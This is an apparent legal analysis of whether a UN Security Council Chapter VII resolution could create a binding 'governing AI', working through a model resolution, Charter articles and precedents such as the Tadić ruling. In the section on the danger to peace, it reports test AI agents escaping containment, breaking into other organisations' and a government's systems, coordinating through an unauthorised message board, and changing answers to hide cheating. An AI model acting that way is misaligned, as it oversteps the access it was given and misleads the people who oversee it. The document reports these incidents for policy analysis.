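# A Security Council Chapter VII resolution as the legal basis for a governing AI

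## The proposal and the Council's powers

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and primary responsibility for international peace and security. Under Chapter VII (Articles 39 to 51) of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, the Council can order measures that every UN member must carry out, including members that had no vote on them. It has used this power to impose sanctions, authorise the use of force, run territories and set up criminal courts. In this report, a governing AI is an artificial intelligence system whose decisions states have a legal duty to follow. Whether the Council could lawfully use Chapter VII to create one is an open legal question.

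A governing AI differs from an advisory one because governments would have a legal duty to follow its decisions. A program that drafts sanctions reports for diplomats is only advisory, because the diplomats can ignore it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, illustrates the distinction with an American criminal case, *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, but required warnings about its limitations and did not let the score determine the sentence. A governing AI's decisions would bind governments in the way that a COMPAS score could not bind a court sentencing a defendant.

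The governing AI's mandate could be modest or enormous. Suppose states have already agreed to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a single AI model.

- **A monitor** checks compliance with rules that others made. It might compare chip sales, electricity records and inspectors' reports, and find that a data centre in one country had broken the ceiling. If states had to accept that finding as settled, the monitor would be a governing AI. If they could take it or leave it, it would be an adviser with good data.
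- **An administrator** applies set measures to particular cases. The Council might have fixed the penalty for breaking the ceiling in advance, say a ban of up to a year on importing advanced chips. The administrator would decide which country the ban fell on, when it began and when the country had done enough to end it.
- **A ruler** makes general rules for all states, and its power to do so has no time limit. It could lower the ceiling for everyone, then require a licence for every large data centre, then move on to laboratories that make synthetic DNA. No government would have agreed to any of those rules beforehand.

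### The Charter machinery

The UN Charter gives five states permanent seats on the Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms, and a state that has just finished a term cannot stand again immediately. The UN has 193 members, so at any time 178 of them have no vote in the Council.

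Those 178 states are nonetheless under the Council's authority, because they accepted it when they joined the UN. In Article 24 the members give the Council "primary responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security" and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25 they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. The Council also makes recommendations, which states don't have to follow, so lawyers read the verbs in a resolution closely. "Decides" normally signals a binding duty, while "recommends" does not. Article 24 also limits the Council by requiring it to act in accordance with the UN's Purposes and Principles.

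Before the Council can take measures under Articles 41 and 42 of Chapter VII, it must find under Article 39 that the peace is under threat, that someone has already broken it, or that a state has committed aggression. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as breaking off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations. The list of examples begins with the words "may include", so the Council can also use measures that the drafters did not name. Article 42 allows force if the Council considers that Article 41 measures would be inadequate or have proved inadequate.

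The Council has no army. Article 43 provided for agreements under which states would place troops at its disposal, but states never concluded any, and in practice the Council authorises willing governments to fight. It also depends on governments for peaceful measures, because Article 48 requires member states to carry out its decisions. A governing AI would depend on governments in the same way. If it ordered a data centre in Nevada to close, the United States would have a duty to close it and would have to act against the owner under American law.

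Three other provisions bear on the proposal. Article 29 lets the Council establish "such subsidiary organs as it deems necessary for the performance of its functions". These are bodies that a principal UN organ creates to help it do its work, such as the committees that oversee sanctions. Under Article 103, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over any conflicting obligations under other international agreements. Since the duty to carry out Council decisions is itself a Charter obligation, a state could not cite a trade agreement to justify continuing to sell chips that the Council had told it to withhold. Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Without that exception, a government could object to most orders about its own laboratories and data centres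 on the ground that they concerned domestic matters.

Under Article 27, a procedural decision needs nine votes from any of the fifteen members. Every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" (Article 27(3)), so any one of the five can veto it by voting no. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a no. A governing AI needs both a finding that the peace is under threat and an order that binds every state. These are plainly matters of substance, so the veto applies to them. A lawyer could argue that setting up a body is procedural, because Article 29, which covers this power, appears in the Charter under the heading "Procedure", but that argument would not extend to the finding or the order.

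### A resolution compared with a treaty

The Council route is attractive because a Chapter VII resolution binds practically every state, while a treaty binds only the states that join it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and all three have them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, tries to address this problem for advanced AI. It allows only parties to run certain kinds of AI infrastructure or own chips that could lead to superintelligence, and the parties deny that access to everyone else. This puts pressure on states outside the treaty, but they still have no legal duty to comply.

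*The Security Council as World Legislator?* (Marschik, 2005) describes two principles that the Council overrides when it makes general law under Chapter VII. The first is that a state ordinarily chooses whether a rule of international law binds it. It can decline to sign a treaty, and it can object persistently while a custom forms (custom is the unwritten law that grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it). The second is that states make rules as legal equals. The Chapter VII route is attractive because it is fast, but it is fast because it leaves out the consent that normally gives states a reason to obey international law.

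Amending the Charter would also bind every member, but it is slower than passing a Council resolution, which needs nine votes and can be done in an afternoon. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Council. With 193 members, that means 129 ratifications, each under the state's own constitutional procedure.

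States are unlikely to consent to a worldwide treaty that hands decisions to a machine, given how many opposed a much more modest UN text. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted on a draft resolution that backed the UN as a place for governments to talk about civilian AI. The United States and the European Union objected, and the draft passed with 79 states in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

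But the same vote counts against the Council route, because one of the leading objectors has a veto. Joris de Mooij's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, New York University, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, told a Council briefing on the most advanced AI systems on 23 September 2026 that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance". A resolution's sponsors would not have to persuade some 180 governments, but they would still have to win over, or at least neutralise, the United States and China, where most of the strongest AI systems come from.

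### The model resolution

No government has put forward a draft, so the legal questions need an invented text to work on. The model resolution has five clauses.

*The Security Council, acting under Chapter VII of the Charter,*

*(A) Determines that the uncontrolled development of artificial intelligence is a threat to the peace;*

*(B) Establishes a body in which an AI system takes the decisions;*

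*(C) Decides that all states shall carry out the decisions of that body;*

*(D) Authorises the body to make general rules for all states;*

*(E) Decides that this mandate shall last until the Council decides otherwise.*

As it stands, this text creates a ruler. Replacing (D) with a fixed list of measures and adding an end date to (E) would create an administrator instead. Narrowing (C) as well, so that states need only accept the body's findings on whether someone has broken an existing rule, would leave a monitor. A defect in (D) would therefore invalidate the ruler version but might not invalidate the other two, whereas a defect in (A) would invalidate all three.

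Clause (A) depends on what counts as a threat to the peace. The Council usually makes that finding about a war, a coup or a weapons programme in a particular country, whereas AI is a technology spread over many countries and companies, and much of its harm lies in the future. The Council has begun to discuss the subject. Four of its members issued a statement on AI on 31 December 2025, which the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* interprets as introducing the subject without claiming any governing role. The September 2026 briefing went further. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which convened it, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist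 who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the members that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). But a briefing falls far short of a formal finding, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* lists the meaning of Article 39 for AI among the matters that remain "underdeveloped".

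Clause (B) raises two separate questions. The first is whether the Council may create an institution with powers of decision, which neither Article 29 nor Article 41 mentions. The Council has done so before, when it set up the UN war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The tribunal's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), known as the Tadić ruling, described a subsidiary organ as the Council's only legal means of setting up such a body. The second question is whether the member of that organ who decides can be a machine, which the Charter's drafters at San Francisco in 1945 had no reason to consider.

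Clause (C) may be the most troublesome of the five, though it looks the simplest. Article 25 obliges members to carry out the decisions *of the Security Council*, and an order from the AI is not, on its face, one of those. The clause addresses this by having the Council decide in advance that states must obey whatever the body later orders. That single decision gives the force of Article 25 to orders no Council member has seen. Whether the Council can do this is a question of delegation, which means transferring a power to another body to use at its own discretion. The answer may depend on how much discretion goes with the power, which is one reason to keep the administrator separate from the ruler.

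Clause (D) raises the issue of legislation. Marschik recounts that until 2001 even the Council's boldest measures related to a specific conflict in a specific territory. Resolution 1373 on terrorism, adopted that year, and resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction, adopted in 2004, then imposed general duties on all states. They are the obvious precedents for clause (D), but only up to a point, because the Council wrote those duties itself and the clause would have something other than the Council write them.

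Clause (E) keeps the mandate in force "until the Council decides otherwise". This leaves the Council formally in charge, but ending the mandate would take a substantive decision, which any permanent member could veto. The clause also raises the questions of how far the Charter limits the Council itself and who, if anyone, could enforce those limits against a mandate with no end date.

### Whether anyone has proposed it

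As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proposed that the Security Council create a governing AI under Chapter VII. Similar proposals exist, but each lacks one half of the idea.

Some writers have imagined an AI with authority over states, but without the Council. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) comes closest to the model resolution. It proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, with the narrow job of keeping the peace. This "night watchman" would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and prevent anyone from building a rival system that might escape its control. The major powers would create it by agreement, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China, and only a consensus of major powers could amend or retire it. Neyman's plan relies mostly on the watchman's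 strength, whereas the model resolution relies on legal duty. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, for example, the watchman would warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed and, if the warning failed, destroy the weapons.

Neyman argues that the rules for amending the watchman should not name the United States and China, because they may not be important in a hundred years. This worry applies more strongly to the Council than to the treaty, because Article 23 of the Charter names the Council's five permanent members. If the Council set up a governing AI, those states would be its gatekeepers for as long as Article 23 named them.

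Rost defines a similar arrangement more exactly and calls it "bounded superintelligent authority". A system far beyond human ability would hold a limited role, such as watching for risks to human survival or verifying compliance with treaties. National institutions would keep all powers not expressly handed over, people could suspend or dissolve the role, and the arrangement would need periodic reauthorisation. The model resolution falls short of that definition in at least two ways, since clause (D) sets no limit on subject matter and clause (E) requires no renewal.

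Rost then tests the bounded version against six standards, among them accountability and people's ability to correct the system, and finds structural failures on four. Better institutional design might repair two of these, but the other two would need new political theory, because people could neither follow the system's reasons nor effectively contest its power. These findings concern legitimacy, and an institution can be lawful without being legitimate in Rost's sense. They still matter for a lawyer, because the law of delegation also assumes that whoever hands over a power can judge how the recipient uses it. Rost reports that no established literature directly addresses such a role for a superintelligence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts instead from what happens after some company, country or coalition builds AI of human-level generality, and does not appeal to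 the Charter.

In the other related proposals, people govern AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio asked the Council in September 2026 for a licensing system for the most advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single international facility with a monopoly on developing advanced models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition of states sets up a technical body to maintain limits on AI research and deployment. The body can act quickly, but any member of the coalition's executive council can veto its decisions. This constrains the body much more than clause (C) constrains the AI, whose decisions take effect unless the Council acts to stop them.

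Two suggestions from people close to the UN would use the Council's authority for almost the opposite purpose. *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI* (Cleobury, 2023) proposes that the major military users of AI declare that humans will remain responsible for decisions, and that a Council resolution endorse those declarations. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council on 24 November 2026 that AI risk needs a multilateral framework with independent oversight, and that humans must always keep control over life-and-death decisions, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A monitor that counts chips could be compatible with that principle, but an administrator whose orders might lead to the use of force probably could not.

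No treatise or case addresses a Security Council resolution establishing a governing AI, so the law has to come from precedents involving other bodies. In the 1990s alone, according to Marschik, the Council administered territories, established war-crimes tribunals, drew borders and decided questions of compensation. People ran all of these, so the relevance of each precedent to an AI depends on why it was lawful. If a court upheld an institution because the Council is free to choose its own peaceful measures, that reasoning applies to an AI about as well as it does to a tribunal. But if the court relied on the independence of the judges and the fairness of their procedure, someone would have to show that an AI can offer the same.

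## Whether advanced AI can be a threat to the peace

Clause (A) of the model resolution determines that the uncontrolled development of artificial intelligence is a threat to the peace. Article 39 of the Charter allows the Council to take binding measures on any of three grounds: an act of aggression, a breach of the peace or a threat to the peace. An act of aggression is one state's use of armed force against another; the General Assembly's 1974 definition lists invasion, bombardment and blockade as examples. A breach of the peace is fighting that has already broken out, normally between states. The Council found one in Korea in 1950, the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Kuwait in 1990. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, but in practice the term means a situation that could lead to fighting, or that the Council considers about as dangerous.

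AI development is not an invasion or a war, so clause (A) has to rely on the word "threat", the most political of the three grounds in Article 39. The Council's members have to judge how likely the harm is and how much risk they will accept, rather than establish a fact such as whether troops have crossed a border. Findings under Article 39 are "fundamentally political rather than strictly legal", according to *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. The judges in the Tadić case took much the same view of the phrase "threat to the peace", but added that the Council must stay within the Charter's Purposes and Principles.

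### How far the Council has stretched the phrase

The Council has long applied the phrase to more than looming wars between states. Five findings mark the main steps.

| Date | Resolution | What the Council called a threat | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 1991 | 713 | The "continuation of this situation", meaning the civil war in Yugoslavia | Banned arms deliveries to the country |
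| 3 December 1992 | 794 | "The magnitude of the human tragedy" in Somalia's civil war | Authorised force to protect relief supplies |
| 28 September 2001 | 1373 | "Any act of international terrorism" | Imposed duties on every state |
| 28 April 2004 | 1540 | The "proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons" and the means of delivering them | Imposed duties on every state |
| 18 September 2014 | 2177 | "The unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" | Urged states to send help and lift travel restrictions |

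When the Council found a threat to the peace in Yugoslavia in 1991, it still cited the effect of the fighting on the border areas of neighbouring states. A year later it based its finding on Somalia on the scale of the suffering inside the country. Resolution 1373 followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, but its finding covers terrorism anywhere, so the threat no longer had to have a location. Resolution 1540 addressed a largely future danger, that terrorists would acquire weapons of mass destruction, and the Council adopted it before any terrorist had used a nuclear weapon.

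Resolution 2177, on Ebola, extended the concept of a threat to the peace furthest in one respect, because a virus has no hostile intentions. The Council reasoned that the outbreak was undermining the stability of the worst-hit countries, some of them only recently out of civil war, and could lead to unrest. It did not treat disease as a threat to the peace in itself. The resolution also gave no binding orders, so it is a better precedent for clause (A) than for clause (C). The Council was even more cautious about Covid-19 in July 2020, when resolution 2532 described the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" international peace. That phrase comes from the Charter's chapter on settling disputes peacefully and falls short of an Article 39 finding.

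These cases resolve most of the obvious objections to clause (A). A threat to the peace does not have to be a war or be tied to one country, and the Council can act before the damage occurs. Clause (A) would still be new in describing a danger that is at once worldwide, mostly in the future, and partly without a hostile actor behind it.

This practice reached a political limit on 13 December 2021, when Russia vetoed a draft resolution by Ireland and Niger on climate change and security. The draft, which more than a hundred states co-sponsored, was mild. It asked the Secretary-General to build climate-related security risks into the UN's work on preventing conflict, and it did not order emissions cuts. Twelve members voted in favour, India joined Russia in voting against, and China abstained.

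Russia argued that treating climate change as a security threat would distract the Council from the real causes of the wars on its agenda. India objected that the subject belonged in the negotiations under the UN's climate convention, where every country has a voice, and that the draft would undermine what those negotiations had achieved. China also doubted that the Council was the right forum and wanted rich countries to keep their existing promises.

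The vote set no legal limit, because a failed draft does not change the Charter, but it is still probably the best guide to how clause (A) would fare. The draft failed despite winning twelve of fifteen votes and containing no binding orders. Like climate change, AI affects every country, does much of its harm by making other dangers worse, and already has UN forums in which all states take part.

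### What the Council has done about AI

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, while it held the presidency. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. The next formal meeting was in December 2024. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked US Secretary of State Antony Blinken for convening it and praised American leadership on AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on the subject.

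By the next meeting, an open debate on 24 September 2025, a new American administration had reversed that position. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", its representative said, according to the UN's summary of the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The representative also said that fixation on "so-called 'existential risks'", among other things, endangers progress. France's delegate wanted the technology to serve peace and the common good, and China's vice-minister Ma Zhaoxu asked for a consensus on global governance. Britain's David Lammy told the Council in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* that superintelligence was "on the horizon". According to Security Council Report, Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy questioned how AI as a general theme related to the Council's mandate.

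The meeting on 23 September 2026, the first on loss of human control, came closest to the subject of clause (A). Four people from outside government briefed the members: Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Bengio told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat", Reuters reported. He divided the threat into catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

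Despite the alarm, the company heads asked for fairly modest measures. Altman and Amodei wanted common testing standards and a system for reporting incidents. Amodei also proposed narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Delangue wanted companies to share complete records of what their AI agents had done, and he warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions. Governments could agree to all of these measures without an Article 39 finding.

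The permanent members disagreed over global regulation of AI. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called on the international community to regulate AI. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the company heads' warnings that "we cannot ignore them because they are right", but he proposed pursuing global standards through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The United States again opposed global governance of AI.

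China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised exclusive technology blocs and called for regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address AI's risks. He also wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). This probably offers less support for the model resolution than it seems to, since "the UN" need not mean the Security Council. When the Council discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals in 2024, China called the subject "highly specialized and technical" and preferred to discuss it elsewhere.

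Russia was the most explicit about whether the Council is the right forum. According to RAPSI's Russian-language report *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, argued that Western states dominate the Council and would use it to impose a self-interested approach to AI on other countries. He pointed out how few seats Africa, Asia and Latin America have. He thought AI-assisted cyberattacks belong in the UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity, and autonomous weapons belong in the expert group in Geneva that already deals with them. These objections are close to the ones that defeated the climate draft, which Russia vetoed.

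On 24 November 2026 the Council held another open debate, on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Secretary-General António Guterres said the Council had "a special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace, Xinhua reported. Fu warned the same meeting against "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He was probably objecting to restrictions on technology exports, but a Chinese diplomat could easily use the same phrase against clause (A).

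None of these meetings appears to have led to a binding text or an Article 39 finding as of early December 2026. In the decade to the end of 2025, the Council held 23 meetings devoted to technology, nearly two thirds of them informal. By March 2026, Security Council Report counted only one text on technology as a subject in its own right, a presidential statement that Switzerland drafted in October 2024. Such statements need the agreement of all fifteen members and do not bind states. In it, the Council recognised that converging scientific fields carry "both promise and risks" for peace. Switzerland and others also tried and failed to get the Secretary-General to report regularly on the subject. In September 2026, members were due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism after tense talks that partly concerned its wording on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council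 LIVE* (2026).

Legal thinking about AI's place under Article 39 is about as undeveloped as the diplomacy. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* traces this to the Council's design. The UN's founders built the Council to deal with identifiable actors and conduct that could be attributed to them, whereas AI brings in private companies and systems whose workings are hard to observe. The paper recommends that the Council clarify how AI relates to threat findings. It is pessimistic about new institutions because even a dedicated AI committee would need a consensus that the permanent members do not have.

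### The argument for clause (A)

A sponsor of the model resolution needs more than a finding that AI is dangerous. The full argument has three premises:

1. Some AI development endangers international peace.
2. The Council may make a finding to that effect.
3. A governing AI is a measure to maintain or restore international peace.

It is possible to accept that AI is dangerous, and that the Council may say so, and still reject a governing AI.

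#### The danger to peace

The newest evidence comes from AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a group of them in a closed environment when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel described how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. In May, OpenAI's agents had also been involved in an incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during tests. On the day of the September meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

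These incidents are good evidence that agents can act against their instructions and outside their developers' control, but they are weaker evidence of a threat to *international peace*. They were break-ins that involved no weapons or troops. Both companies in the Hugging Face case were American, and although the Australian case crossed a border, the two countries are allies.

States that write to the Security Council about alleged cyberattacks by other states rarely invoke Article 39, according to Security Council Report. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 over an attack on its government's computer systems. Georgia reported a large cyberattack on its courts, government and media in 2019, which Britain and the United States blamed on Russian military intelligence. Iran and Russia denied responsibility. Council members discussed the Georgian case in private in 2020, with no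 formal outcome. If alleged attacks by one government on another have not led the victims to ask for a finding of a threat to the peace, a few escaped test agents would be a weak basis for one.

France's argument about weapons is stronger. The Council has already found that the spread of biological and chemical weapons is a threat to the peace. To make a similar finding about AI, it would need evidence that particular systems make the necessary expertise much easier to obtain, but no new legal idea. Amodei singled out the same danger.

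Loss of control is harder to fit into the Council's existing practice, because the worst outcomes are forecasts and the permanent members disagree about them. A respectable argument for acting on forecasts anyway is that the dangers of a new technology may become clear only once it is in wide use, when they may be harder to contain. Resolution 1540 shows that the Council can act early, but when it was adopted in 2004, diplomats knew what a nuclear weapon does. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what an AI system that permanently escaped human control would do, so the Council would have to rely heavily on experts, and it has no regular way of consulting them.

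Resolution 1540 is also a poor model for loss of control because the Council called the spread of weapons a threat, not the weapons themselves, and all five permanent members kept theirs. A finding about the spread of AI would likewise fall mainly on countries that do not yet have the strongest systems. That makes some sense for misuse, which becomes more likely as more people have access. But the danger of loss of control is greatest where the strongest systems are, which at present means the United States and China, so a finding aimed at that danger would have to cover two states that can veto it.

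The premise therefore holds for some kinds of AI development and not for "the uncontrolled development of artificial intelligence" in general, which would include an unregulated program for sorting holiday photographs. A more defensible clause (A) might read:

*(A) Determines that the development of AI systems that could escape human control, or help people to make biological or chemical weapons, without adequate safeguards, is a threat to the peace;*

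#### The Council's power to say so

Under the UN Charter, a danger that arises from software can be a threat to the peace if its effects are grave enough, and Article 39 leaves that judgment to the Security Council. The Charter's rules on peace and security depend on effects and do not single out technologies. Similarly, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses.

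The usual objection, that AI should be left to other forums, is weak as an argument about what the Council *may* do, because Article 39 does not exclude a subject that another body is discussing. In the Council's 2024 debate on cyber threats, Egypt argued that the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body" on matters that need inclusive negotiations. Russia has expressed concern about pre-empting the specialised forums, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But the World Health Organization was already responsible for responding to Ebola when the Council adopted resolution 2177, and several terrorism treaties were in force before resolution 1373.

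Egypt's point is stronger against clause (D), which would let the AI make general rules. In 2023, Brazil opposed a new forum for cyber norms in the Council but accepted that the Council might have to respond to "specific cyber incidents" with tangible effects on peace and security. By analogy, a finding about a particular AI system that had attacked a country's power grid would be much easier to defend than one about AI development everywhere.

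Despite the Council's latitude, a finding of a threat made in bad faith or without any factual basis would fall outside the Charter's purposes, even if no court could overturn it. A finding like the narrower clause (A) would avoid this problem, because its sponsors could cite the 2026 incidents, the scientific panel's work and the companies' own warnings. In late 2026 the United States would probably veto such a finding, but its position can change. It convened a Council meeting on AI in 2024, then rejected centralised control of AI in 2025.

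#### A governing AI as the remedy

Article 39 allows the Council to decide on measures "to maintain or restore international peace and security". A measure under Chapter VII therefore needs some connection with the threat that the Council has found. The Charter does not specify how close the connection must be or require the Council to choose the mildest peaceful measure. The International Court of Justice set a low bar in a 1962 opinion on UN expenses, holding that an action is presumed to be within the UN's powers if the UN can fairly claim that it was appropriate to one of the UN's stated purposes.

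Governments, at least, treat the need for a threat to the peace as a real limit on Chapter VII action. In July 2002, under pressure from the United States, the Council used Chapter VII to ask the International Criminal Court to hold off for a year on cases against UN peacekeepers whose governments had not joined the court. Canada and other states objected that no threat to the peace justified the measure. The Council adopted it anyway and renewed it once, but the weak link between threat and remedy made it hard to keep in force, and in 2004 the United States gave up on a further renewal for lack of support.

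A monitor would pass the test fairly easily. If unsafe training of powerful models is the threat, checking who is training them is an obvious response, and Amodei asked for roughly this kind of verification. The sponsors would still have to explain why an AI should make the decisions rather than human inspectors. They might say that there is too much data on chip sales, electricity use and network activity for inspectors to check in time. An administrator would also pass if its measures applied only to states that had broken the limits, and ended when the breach did. Sanctions committees already work within similar constraints.

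Answering a danger from AI with another AI is awkward, though. Bengio told the Council that AI agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating. A monitor that did this would be worse than none, because states would have a legal duty to accept its findings. Bengio also listed concentration of power as a threat, and a machine that makes rules for 193 countries would be an extreme case of it. The sponsors' best reply is that clause (A) covers only *uncontrolled* AI. But then the resolution has to contain the controls, and in its original form it contains hardly any, so it could create the kind of AI that clause (A) calls a threat.

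A more serious problem is that the governing AI's mandate can grow far beyond the danger that justified it. It might extend its rules from the ceiling on computing power to laboratories that make synthetic DNA, because AI could help someone design a pathogen. That connection to peace is clear enough. It might then ration electricity for data centres, because their demand for energy is causing friction between countries, a problem Guterres raised in November 2026. Finally, it might order governments to pay an income to workers whom AI has displaced, because mass unemployment breeds unrest and unrest can lead to war. Each of these rules can be linked to peace, but if such a long chain of causes is enough, almost any rule about taxes, schools or diets will qualify, and the words "to maintain or restore" will no longer limit anything.

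Defenders of a broad mandate can cite the Council's January 1992 meeting of heads of state, where members declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability had become a threat to peace and security. They can also cite Article 55 of the Charter, under which the UN promotes higher living standards, employment and health because peaceful relations require stability and well-being. But Article 60 gives responsibility for that work to the General Assembly and, under its authority, the Economic and Social Council, and neither can order states to adopt economic or social policies. The Charter's drafters recognized that welfare affects peace but did not assign it to the Security Council, the one organ with general power to command states, and a governing AI with a mandate for general welfare would undo that choice.

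Kosovo is the best counterexample. In 1999 the Council put the territory under a UN mission that went on to exercise nearly every public power, including running the police, courts, customs and taxes. It did so because Yugoslav forces had withdrawn after a war, and the fighting might have resumed if nobody governed the territory's roughly two million people. France and Brazil have working governments, and a danger from AI laboratories does not stop those governments from running schools or collecting taxes, so the Council would not have the reason it had in Kosovo to take over those functions.

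Better drafting could fix part of this. Clause (D) could allow only rules that are necessary to prevent the dangers named in the narrower clause (A), and require the body to publish its reasons for each rule. States could then argue about whether the rule on DNA laboratories fits the finding, using a test that the original clause lacks.

The connection also has to last. When the Council renews sanctions, it commonly restates that the situation is still a threat to the peace, but clause (E) requires no such finding. By 2040, engineers might have solved the control problem, or the danger might come from a technology that the original finding does not mention. The governing AI would still be issuing orders based on what the Council believed when it adopted clause (A).

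## Creating an institution: the Tadić ruling

Clause (B) of the model resolution creates a body in which an AI system makes the decisions. The Council must have the power to create such a body before the question of whether an AI can do the job arises. The best authority on that power is a ruling of 2 October 1995 in the case of Duško Tadić, the first defendant before the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY). Tadić argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. He lost, and the judges' reasons are the closest thing there is to a legal test for clause (B).

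### How the case arose

In August 1992 the Council used Chapter VII to order all sides in the Yugoslav wars to obey international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and prisoners in wartime. It warned that it would need to take further measures if they did not. The atrocities continued, and in February 1993 the Council decided to establish an international tribunal. It did not specify how, and asked the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, for proposals within 60 days.

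Boutros-Ghali's answer, the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General*, compared a treaty with a Chapter VII resolution. A treaty, the normal method, would allow careful drafting and let each state choose whether to join, but it would take a long time, and the states that mattered most might never ratify it. A resolution would bind every state at once. He recommended the resolution and thought the matter too urgent for the General Assembly to help draft the tribunal's statute. Sponsors of a governing AI would make much the same case.

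The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 827 (1993)* on 25 May 1993, by fifteen votes to none. It found that the situation in the former Yugoslavia was still a threat to the peace, as clause (A) does for AI. It created a tribunal "for the sole purpose" of prosecuting people for serious violations of humanitarian law committed there since 1 January 1991, and required all states to cooperate with the tribunal and comply with its judges' orders. This is the nearest precedent for clause (C), because the Council bound states to obey orders that the judges had not yet issued. But the orders concerned a short list of practical matters, such as tracing witnesses, producing evidence and surrendering suspects.

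The vote was unanimous, but the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand Two Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1993) shows that some members had serious doubts. China voted in favour because of the emergency, but maintained that states should create a tribunal by treaty and ratify it under their own laws. It warned against setting a precedent for abusing Chapter VII. Brazil also preferred a treaty, and wanted the General Assembly to consider the matter. Both insisted that the tribunal was a response to unique circumstances and set no precedent. Eighteen months later, the Council nevertheless created a second tribunal, for Rwanda, with China abstaining. China's objection would apply more strongly to a governing AI, and China can veto a resolution to create one.

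German police arrested Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, in Munich in 1994. The tribunal asked Germany to hand over the case, and Germany suspended its own investigation and surrendered him in April 1995. The alleged crimes included murder, rape and torture, according to the press release ICTY's *Appeals Chamber Judges unanimously confirm the Tribunal's jurisdiction* (1995). In June his lawyers asked for the charges to be dismissed, arguing that only a treaty or a Charter amendment could have created the tribunal.

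The three judges of the Trial Chamber declined to rule on that argument. In the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion on Jurisdiction* (1995), they held that the tribunal was a criminal tribunal with a specific job, and "not a constitutional court" that could examine the acts of UN organs. They still commented on the defence's points and rejected nearly all of them.

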